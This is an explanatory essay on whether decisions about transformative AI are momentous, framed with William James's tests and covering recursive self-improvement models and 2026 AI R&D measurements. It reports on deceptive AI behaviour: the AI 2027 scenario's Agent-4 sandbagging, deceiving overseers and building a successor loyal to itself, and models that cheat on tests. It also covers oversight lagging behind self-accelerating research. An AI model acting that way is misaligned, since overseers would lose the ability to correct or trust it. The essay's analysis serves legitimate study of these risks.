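# Are choices about transformative AI momentous or ordinary technology decisions?

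## The dispute and the terms it needs

People who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what kind of decisions its development involves. Some hold that humanity will face at least one enormously important choice about advanced AI and will have only one chance to make it. Others regard AI as a powerful but familiar kind of technology, like electricity or the internet, and expect societies to steer it the same way, through many decisions that they can revise. The disagreement affects laws, company policies and research budgets. It also bears on an older philosophical question about whether a person who lacks good evidence may decline to make up their mind.

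### One release, described twice

In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic had to decide what to do with a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model could, without human help, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (security flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. That ability could help people repair software or break into it. Staff reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before opening an early version to wide use inside the company on 24 February. After seeing what the model could do, Anthropic limited outside access to testers and a small number of partners, who were to use it for defensive security work. The partner programme was called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's own safety policy did not require this restriction. Anthropic described its decision in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a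 new model, which was published on 7 April according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, treat a step like this as a way to gain time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they grant that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. But models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by only months, so restrictions can gain only about that much time. They care more about what defenders do in the meantime, especially whether schools, hospitals and power grid operators find and fix their own weak points. Project Glasswing, they write, is important but not enough. On this description, Anthropic made one adjustable decision among thousands, and it later adjusted that decision. Later in 2026 it released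 a successor in two forms, a version with safeguards for general use and a fully capable version for limited distribution. In *Behold Mythos!*, the education company DeepLearning.AI called that split a reasonable approach while security teams continue their work.

Someone who expects a momentous choice worries about where the same events lead. Anthropic itself wrote in the system card that it found it "alarming" that the world seems on track to build superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry. It also assesses the danger that an AI system with wide access to sensitive assets could take actions that irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe. That danger begins when staff put the model to work, even before public release, which is why the 24-hour review came before internal use.

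By November 2026 the question of release had become more pressing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some people in these debates wanted to reserve such models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If so, the most important decision may be whether to train the model, or whether to let it operate on the company's own computers, in which case the public argument about release comes too late. Mills's sources are anonymous, and their accounts are better evidence of what insiders fear than of what the models would do.

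Even if the two sides agreed on every fact in this story, they would still disagree about whether there would be time to correct a serious mistake made at any of these points.

### James's three tests

The American philosopher William James worked out a vocabulary for such disagreements in *The Will to Believe* (1896), a lecture about religious faith. He calls anything that someone may propose for our belief a "hypothesis", and a decision between two hypotheses an "option". His examples show that he also meant "option" to cover choices between courses of action. He sorts options by whether they are living, forced and momentous.

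An option is living when both sides of it strike a person as real possibilities. For James, liveness is a relation between a hypothesis and a particular thinker, measured by the thinker's willingness to act, so an option that is living for one person may be dead for another. This is part of why people in the AI dispute talk past one another. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it. Whether humanity should build one is therefore something like a dead option for them, as a choice between two religions would be for James's audience if they felt drawn to neither.

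An option is forced when declining to choose has the same effect as choosing one side. James's example of an unforced option is choosing whether to go out with or without your umbrella, because you can stay in. His example of a forced option is "Either accept this truth or go without it," because a person who declines to choose goes without the truth.

James illustrates a momentous option by imagining that he is the polar explorer Fridtjof Nansen and invites you to join his expedition to the North Pole. You would probably never get another such offer. Accepting would give you at least a chance at lasting fame, and refusing would lose it as surely as trying and failing. James calls an option trivial when the opportunity is not unique, the stake is insignificant, or the decision can be reversed if it later proves unwise. His example is a chemist who spends a year testing a hypothesis and gets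 no clear result. The chemist has lost a year but can start on something else.

The "or" in that list matters. Any one of the marks makes an option trivial, so a momentous option has to escape all of them: it must be unique *and* significant *and* irreversible. A critic who denies that some decision about AI is momentous therefore has to establish only one thing, for instance that the chance will come round again. The defender has to establish all three, and about the same decision. People easily lose sight of this because the size of the stake crowds out everything else. A decision that affects billions of people but that a legislature can reopen next year is trivial by James's definition, odd as the word sounds. (The definition does leave room for degrees. James says only that the polar offer would "probably" be your last.)

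Being forced and being momentous are separate properties of a choice. *The Will to Believe*, a set of Princeton University course notes on James, gives the example of choosing whether or not to jump around like a rabbit. The choice is forced because you must do one or the other, but it has no importance. A choice can also be momentous without being forced. Suppose that Nansen invites you to the North Pole and a rival invites you to the South Pole, that both ships sail this week, and that neither man will ask again. The choice between the two expeditions is momentous, but it is not forced, because you can turn both men down and stay at home.

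Wording can make a choice look forced. According to the notes from Princeton University, any option of the form "do X now or don't do X now" is forced, because putting X off means not doing it now. Nearly every decision about AI can be phrased this way. Anthropic's choice about Mythos Preview was forced when put as "release it to everyone today, or don't", but not when put as "release it to everyone or lock it away", because the company could take a course in between, and did. Neither phrasing settles whether the decision was momentous. Holding the model back was reversible, since Anthropic could have released it the following month. It is harder to say how much of a general release the company could have reversed.

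### Belief, credence and action

James was writing against the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who held that it is wrong, always and for everyone, to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford's example was a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an old ship and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford judged him equally guilty whether the ship sinks or arrives safely. James answered that a person may believe ahead of the evidence when an option is living, forced and momentous and the intellect cannot settle it.

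Both men wrote about belief, and James tied it tightly to conduct, saying that willingness to act irrevocably practically *means* belief. That link is too tight for decisions about AI, because a person might withhold belief, credence or action without withholding the other two. A belief is the attitude of taking a claim to be true. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. An action is what the person, company or government does. A homeowner who buys fire insurance acts on the possibility of a fire without believing that one will happen, and may never have assigned it a probability.

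In one case from the AI debate, Anthropic acted without deciding whether its model Mythos Preview had passed a danger threshold. The company wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It still applied strong safeguards, including automatic real-time filters.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor say they have not tried to quantify probabilities. They argue that nobody can do this well for AI risk, because forecasters have neither a set of similar past events to count nor a precise model to calculate from. They still advise governments to invest in resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and to reject nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who can obtain dangerous AI capabilities. However, they call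 their forecast the "median outcome", which is itself a claim about probability, because it implies that outcomes on either side are about equally likely.

Others in the dispute have a credence about a claim without believing or disbelieving it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three forecasters known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates very fast. The forecasters gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, faster and more cheaply. The forecaster whose median is 2033 thinks the odds that it will arrive by then are about even. He doesn't believe that it will arrive by then or that it won't, but he can still make plans.

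In philosophy, someone suspends judgment when they have considered a claim and neither believe nor disbelieve it. A person facing a forced option has to choose, because doing nothing counts as one of the choices, but they can still suspend judgment. For example, a company's directors can release a model or hold it back while remaining undecided about whether it is dangerous.

### What each side holds

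Two terms for advanced AI recur in this dispute, one defined by effects and the other by ability. Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, whatever its particular abilities and however long the change takes. The joint statement in Asterisk describes strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans. Strong AGI that a laboratory built but never deployed would transform very little, while much weaker systems might remake an economy over fifty years. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, as the industrial revolution automated most physical ones, so they don't dispute the idea of transformative AI. But they doubt that strong AGI will arrive soon, or that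 anyone will produce it inside a laboratory.

The momentous-choice view holds that AI development involves at least one decision that is unique, high-stakes and irreversible. A common candidate is the decision to let AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said in a December 2025 *Guardian* interview, which appears in Magzter's *Ultimate Risk: AI Pioneer Warns of Danger of Humans Losing Control*, that humanity will have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He called it "the biggest decision", one that could set off a beneficial explosion of intelligence or be the moment when people lose control. The concern is that societies usually learn to handle a technology by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, but people might be unable to correct a system more capable than its overseers. Proponents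 of this view differ over how much choice is left. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in an essay covered by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), describes a turbulent and inevitable "rite of passage" for the species. His colleague Jack Clark writes in Import AI (2026) that slowing down would probably be good if the world could coordinate it. Nobody has an option, in James's sense, about something inevitable, so on Amodei's account people can choose only how to go through the passage, whereas Clark leaves some room to choose when.

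The normal technology view is Narayanan and Kapoor's position that AI's effects, however large, will unfold gradually and under human control, as those of electricity did. They argue that benefits and risks arise more when people deploy AI than when laboratories develop it, and that deployment is slow and offers many places to intervene. In *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, they state that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, no decision to cross a particular threshold could be the momentous one. But their original essay excludes military AI from the analysis, and Narayanan said in a July lecture, AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), that the framework is correct unless and until some discontinuity arrives, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which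 then do the same. They offer the view as both a forecast and a prescription, so a person could suspend judgment on the forecast and still take the advice.

Their "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, so the word does not mean minor. In a 2025 guide in their newsletter, they add that it does not mean mundane or predictable either, and that in an ideal world they would have called the essay "AI as Technology". The journalist Derek Thompson rejects their conclusions about safety, but in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) he also stresses that they never claimed AI was boring or unimportant. The harms they expect from normal AI include mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and massive job losses in particular occupations, and they compare these harms with the upheavals of the industrial revolution. Both sides therefore accept that the stakes are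 significant. They disagree about James's other two marks, which are whether any decision about AI comes only once and whether people could reverse it if it proved unwise.

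## How self-accelerating AI research could create a choice made only once

Most arguments that some decision about AI will come only once describe a sequence of events that starts inside the companies that build it. AI systems take over the work of AI research, the research speeds up, the systems gain abilities faster than people learn to check them, and somebody decides to go ahead when nobody could repair a mistake. Each step could happen without leading to the next. For example, AI could do all the research but speed it up only briefly, or research could speed up a great deal while people stay in control.

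In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, think this conclusion is too hasty. Even if AI did all the research, progress might slow down because good ideas or some other input ran short.

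### When progress feeds on itself

Their starting point is the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. Write A for the level of a laboratory's software. A is high when the laboratory needs little computing power to train a system of a given ability. (By one yardstick, the training time it takes to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026.)

How fast A grows depends on two numbers. The first, λ (lambda), is the return to research effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort is wasted, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The second, β (beta), is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves. With a fixed staff of human researchers, A grows at a proportional rate of c·A^(−β), where c is a constant, so progress slows as the easy ideas run out.

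If AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes c·A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement makes the next one come sooner. If β is larger, the workforce keeps growing but its problems get harder faster, so growth slows.

Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(−(λ−β)) times as long as the last. Each doubling therefore takes about 87% as long as the one before it if λ−β is +0.2, and about 115% as long if λ−β is −0.2.

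| Doubling | Months it takes, λ−β = +0.2 | Months since the start | Months it takes, λ−β = −0.2 | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12.0 | 12 | 12.0 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 22 | 13.8 | 26 |
| 3rd | 9.1 | 32 | 15.8 | 42 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 46 | 20.9 | 81 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 70 | 41.8 | 242 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The laboratory at +0.2 reaches that point in under six years, and the laboratory at −0.2 in about twenty. At +0.2, each doubling takes so much less time than the one before that infinitely many would fit into about 93 months. No real software improves without limit, so some assumption of the model has to fail before then, but it might not fail until late in that period.

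An outsider would have trouble telling the two laboratories apart early on. After two doublings, the gap between them is little more than three months, and published estimates of AI progress are much less precise than that.

When λ−β is negative, progress fizzles out in the mathematical sense, but it can go a very long way first. Suppose automation cuts the first doubling from 12 months to one, and λ−β is −0.2. Each doubling then takes longer than the last, but the laboratory still gets its thousandfold improvement in about 20 months.

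λ and β may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will probably be better at improving some parts of the training process than others. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. After that, the parts that AI can't improve limit the speed of progress.

### Whether ideas run out first

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that sustained, accelerating growth in machine intelligence is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not given strong enough evidence for it. He points out that researchers find the easy ideas first, so later progress is harder. An accelerating process will also eventually be limited by its slowest step, and physical resources are finite. Finally, exponential growth in computing power has often produced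 only linear gains in performance. Chess ratings, for example, rise roughly linearly as computing power grows exponentially.

There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. But this shows only that β is above zero, which believers in acceleration accept, while Thorstad's argument requires β to be larger than λ.

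When research effort and its results both grow steadily, dividing the growth rate of the results by the growth rate of the effort gives a rough estimate of λ/β. Over the four decades that Bloom and colleagues studied, chip density grew about 35% a year and research effort about 7%, which puts λ/β near 5. That is well above 1, so progress in chip density would accelerate if chips could do chip research.

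For AI software, the ratio is exactly at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues put the yearly growth of both algorithmic efficiency and research effort at threefold, so λ/β is 1 and λ−β is zero. The match is exact only because these figures are rounded. The estimates they list for the yearly efficiency gain range from 1.5-fold, for small training runs, to tenfold, for the whole process of making a model. If effort tripled in every case, λ/β could be from about 0.4 to 2.1. The figure for effort is also uncertain, because companies publish almost nothing about how much computing power they use to run AI researchers.

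Thorstad's point about linear gains depends on the units. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Acceleration depends on how much extra research a better system gets done, which a straight line on a benchmark doesn't measure. His complaint about the burden of proof is stronger, because an argument that needs λ to exceed β shouldn't rest on data too imprecise to distinguish 0.4 from 2.1.

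### Running out of chips or data

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. By an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If a laboratory suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. *AI 2027* acknowledges that without better selection of experiments, research would hit "sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks" (quoted in Mahajan and colleagues, 2025, *TastyBench*).

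Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. Experiments found it about 6 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in training runs of about 10^15 operations, and 28 times as efficient at about 10^17. Past progress in algorithms may therefore have depended heavily on the growing stock of chips. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could achieve less than the historical record suggests.

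Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, agrees that this counts against an explosion driven by software alone, but only slightly. He argues that AI companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and that training runs don't grow enough in that time to distort the result much. He makes clear that he is guessing about company practice, and he asks the companies to publish the data that would settle it.

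Data could be a bottleneck too. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained language models on combinations of the two. Over that period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds at full scale, AI that is very good at redesigning models will be working on the smaller source of progress. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a tiny fraction of what leading companies use. AI systems can also improve the data, by filtering text and building training exercises.

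In December 2026, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published the pretraining loss of the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). This loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and it has fallen over time. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reported a statement by his colleague Sam McCandlish that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations each to train. Outsiders tended to assume a higher figure.

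These figures weaken the claim that progress has come mainly from ever larger training runs. They don't address the worry about experiments, because 10^26 is the size of one final run and excludes the trials before it. They also don't show the sign of λ−β, because algorithms can improve fast either when each unit of effort achieves a lot or when the company puts in an enormous amount of it.

### What the 2026 measurements found

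Anthropic, which has an interest in the findings, published the most detailed account of AI doing AI research, *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

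The company also gave each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asked it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The goal and scoring for this test were fixed in advance.

Judgment is harder to test. Anthropic's staff picked 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice, showed models the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because the researchers had chosen badly in every case, the company repeated the test on 127 moments when they had chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20%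 of the time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a more careful attempt to measure the same kind of judgment. It has eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training text for a small language model. The model being tested proposes experiments and interprets the results, while the same separate AI agent writes the code in every run. Each attempt gets 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100, a chip for training AI. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, had at least two attempt each task with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model that reaches the expert's score in half the chip time has a "compute multiplier" of 2.

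Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, scored 2.3. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the trend is clearer than any single score. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The same runs show no sign of acceleration if one ignores chip time and compares only final scores with the expert's. By that measure, the models' results have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. So models have quickly become faster at reaching a good answer, but their best answers have improved at the same pace as before. Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI system label 540 of the models' submissions for originality. None contained an invented component, but neither did the human experts' submissions. Forty hours on a well-defined problem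 may not allow or require much invention.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on, and models do worse at that. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025, asked them for proposals, and compared more than 90,000 of these with what researchers published in 2026. The models' ideas fell well short of those from the human research communities. However, a proposal can differ from what people published and still be good.

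Cunningham and colleagues calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, adds at least 15% to research effort. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain over a period in which Claude models rose by 16 points, or about 9% a point. The fourfold figure is probably too high, but even 9% is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues add that the effect per point appears to be growing.

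Jaffe and Sherburn put their own trend into this calculation. If AI directs every experiment and the company spends nothing on human researchers, the loop sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the research value of more capable AI workers. If a third of the spending still goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and only if experiments take no more than about 30% of the budget. Jaffe and Sherburn also put the trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model by some of the people behind *AI 2027*. This raised the share of simulations in which better research judgment alone produces runaway acceleration from 51% to 88%. They describe both results as naive extrapolations.

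The 15% threshold comes from setting λ/β at 1. If the true ratio were 0.8, the threshold would be about 19%. TasteVal can't show whether λ−β is positive, because the calculation assumes it is zero and then tests whether AI adds enough effort to make research self-accelerating. The tasks can't measure β either, because they stay equally hard for every model, while β describes how research gets harder as the field advances.

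In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an outside evaluation group, used the company's internal data to assess the overall pace of progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further. Readers can't check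 much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

The second measurement is of pretraining loss at OpenAI. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that the loss had been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025.

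Progress has sped up, probably in large part because of AI. That doesn't show whether λ−β is positive or negative, because a sudden large increase in AI research labour speeds up progress at once in either case. The sign matters only later, when a company can add research effort only through better software. Companies are nowhere near that point. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. To estimate λ/β, an outsider would need to know how fast total research effort grew over the same months as the software, and no company has published that.

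### Progress faster than its overseers

For oversight, the sign of λ−β may matter less than how much the software changes while people are reviewing it. Suppose it takes 12 months to understand a new generation of systems and agree on rules for them. In the table's +0.2 laboratory, software efficiency doubles once during a review that begins on the first day. If the review begins after the tenth doubling instead, efficiency doubles more than five times before it ends, and the laboratory's software is then about 38 times as efficient as the software the rules were written for. In the −0.2 laboratory, efficiency goes through about a quarter of one doubling during the same late review.

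This calculation includes no sudden jump. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a gradual increase in automation was more likely than "a singular, discontinuous moment" of recursive self-improvement. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* agrees that there will be no such moment, but replies that its own continuous curves still grow very fast. It compares them to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every millimetre and which you still wouldn't want to ski down. This answers anyone who assumes that gradual change is safe. But the argument depends on how steep the curve is and how long mistakes take to correct, which can be much longer with a treaty than with a software patch.

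People already have trouble telling how far along this acceleration is. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

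Human review also slows AI research, so progress won't necessarily outrun oversight. Anthropic reports that as Claude wrote more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the steps that haven't got faster limit the speed of the whole process. If a company insists on human review, its reviewers limit how much it can accelerate. Progress can outrun them only if someone lets through code that no person has read, or hands the reading to another AI system. Anthropic already has Claude read every proposed change before it is merged.

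Some people inside the companies want to set limits on the pace in advance. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that each laboratory adopt common limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and promise not to cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He also pointed out that pretraining loss doesn't measure the effects of the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay under such a limit and still build a much better AI researcher.

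### The argument that there is only one attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if oversight of a superhuman system falls behind, the company could not notice its mistake and try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how companies make AI. Developers train a system until it behaves well in the situations that training covers, rather than writing its goals into it, so its goals may differ from the intended ones in ways that show only in other situations. All the developers' tests take place while the system is too weak to take control away from people. No test can safely show how it will behave once it is strong enough, because a system that could take over during a test might do so. If the developers' methods fail once the system is that strong, nobody will be able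 to learn from the failure, so the methods have to work the first time, on a kind of system that nobody has handled before. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test a probe on the ground for as long as they like, but probes still fail, and nobody can go and fix one after launch.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who shares many of Yudkowsky's worries, had answered an earlier version of this argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He wrote that people may have to get alignment right on the first attempt that counts, but that this doesn't prevent them from learning from earlier attempts. Weaker systems also deceive people and cheat on tests, but they do limited harm, and researchers can study why they behave this way.

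An experiment in Anthropic's essay offers some support to both sides. The company had a team of Claude agents study whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a small version of the problem people will face with superhuman systems. A model trained by a weaker supervisor normally performs worse than it would if trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. Yudkowsky and Soares would predict that a safety method that does well on small systems would falter on larger ones. On the other hand, the researchers discovered the problem by testing the method, and nobody was harmed.

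The disagreement depends on how closely the last system whose failure people could recover from resembles the first whose failure they couldn't. If the two are nearly alike, most of what researchers learned from the earlier system will apply to the later one, which will be a small step beyond many earlier attempts. If several doublings separate them, those lessons may not apply. The speed of research therefore matters to the one-attempt argument, even though Yudkowsky and Soares don't base it on a growth model. Anthropic adds that when models build their successors, rare faults in today's models could compound over generations, becoming more frequent and less well understood. In that case, the last system people examined closely may be several generations older than the first one whose failure they couldn't recover from.

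### The branch point in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* presents this choice in a fictional scenario. By September 2027, a company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Then the company's researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. It does better at some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its processing, as if part of its effort had been going into something else, and tools for reading its internal states detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover. The evidence is inconclusive. With a Chinese project a couple of months behind, a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

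The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee continues with quick fixes, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, and people eventually lose control permanently. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, and investigators confirm that it has been deceiving them. The company then shuts it down, goes back to an older system, and builds successors whose reasoning people can read.

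By James's tests, only a vote to carry on is irreversible. If the members slow down and turn out to be wrong, they lose some weeks of their lead but can start Agent-4 again, whereas if carrying on is the mistake, they can't change course later. If Agent-4 keeps working while they deliberate, the option is also forced, because putting off the vote has the same effect as voting to carry on.

*AI 2027* is a story deliberately written to branch at one clear decision. It makes the chain of events easy to picture but doesn't show that the chain is likely. A real company might never get such a clear warning, or might get one every month. The vote also comes after many earlier decisions, including those to automate the research and to let Agent-4 work largely unsupervised, and a critic could reasonably say that these mattered more.

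Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the outside world adopts new technology slowly, whatever happens inside a laboratory. The AI Futures Project answers that this hardly applies to the laboratories themselves, which face little regulation, are very good at using AI and have strong reasons to use their newest models immediately. In its view, the decisive period ends before the rest of the economy has to adopt anything.

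A single committee may also be unable to settle the matter by voting to stop. Anthropic writes that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change which company is in front. A meaningful pause would require several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. OpenBrain's committee could lose control of the future with one vote to proceed, but a vote to stop would keep the choice open only as long as its rivals stopped too.

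## How slow adoption would keep AI decisions gradual

Suppose a laboratory does set off an accelerating loop, and within a year its software is a thousand times as efficient. On the normal technology view, very little outside the laboratory would have changed yet. Someone would still have to turn the software into products, people would have to decide to use them, and companies, hospitals and courts would have to reorganise their work. If those steps take years, people get many chances to notice a mistake made in the laboratory and respond to it.

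Narayanan and Kapoor, restating their thesis for AI as Normal Technology in 2025, describe a long causal chain between what AI can do and its effects on society. They call this "a very weak claim". It is weak if it means only that the chain exists, since everyone agrees that an AI system has to be run before it can affect the world. But their conclusion also requires the chain to be slow, particularly where the damage would occur, which is a much stronger claim that evidence could support or undermine.

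### Four stages and what slows each of them

The 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes the invention of AI methods from the innovation that turns them into products and from people's adoption of those products. In his July 2026 lecture, published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan made adaptation a separate stage, in which organisations rebuild themselves around the technology.

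Electricity went through all four stages on its way into factories. Scientists and engineers worked out the principles of electromagnetism and the merits of alternating and direct current. Others built appliances that ran on electric power. Factory owners then used electricity to replace the single massive steam engine that drove their machines through gears and belts, but they changed nothing else and gained little. It took about 40 years to develop a layout that worked, with power sent wherever a machine needed it and the whole building arranged around the production line. Owners also had to train and hire workers differently. The economist Paul David found that the productivity gains took decades to show up fully in the statistics.

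Narayanan thinks that people today use AI without having reorganized their work around it. He says this reorganization has not really started even in software engineering, which adopted AI early. He speculates that when it happens, teams might have programs made just for them, and there might be little need for software companies. He expects changes of that kind to take decades.

Each stage has its own speed limit. Invention slows down when researchers focus on fashionable ideas and neglect others, as they neglected neural networks for decades, or when they lack the chips to try something new. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that their argument holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast.

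Innovation is slow when products have to learn from real-world use and mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero mastered board games within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more driving and so produced better data. That loop took over two decades because safety limited how much driving the developers could add at each step. The AI Futures Project answers that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so the delay mostly reflects how inefficiently today's systems learn from data. This is a fair point about learning, but a company also has to show other people that its cars are safe. Because serious crashes are rare, that takes a great many miles, however quickly the cars learned.

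Adoption takes time, even when a company releases a product to everyone on the same day, because people have to change their habits and learn where the product fails. Adoption is slowest where failure is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' futures, such as whether someone will commit a crime, and found that most still ran on decades-old statistical techniques. They give a good reason for this caution: a sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company, seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so some of its apparent accuracy in testing came from cases doctors had already recognized.

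Adaptation depends on laws, contracts and training, and on some processes that computers can't speed up. Narayanan gives the example of medicine, where clinical trials often require thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. If an AI system proposed a perfect cancer drug tomorrow, the drug would still have to go through a trial.

### A forecast that depends partly on its own advice

Narayanan and Kapoor use the statement "AI is normal technology" to describe current AI as a tool that people control, to predict that it will stay one, and to argue that people should treat it as one. They think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

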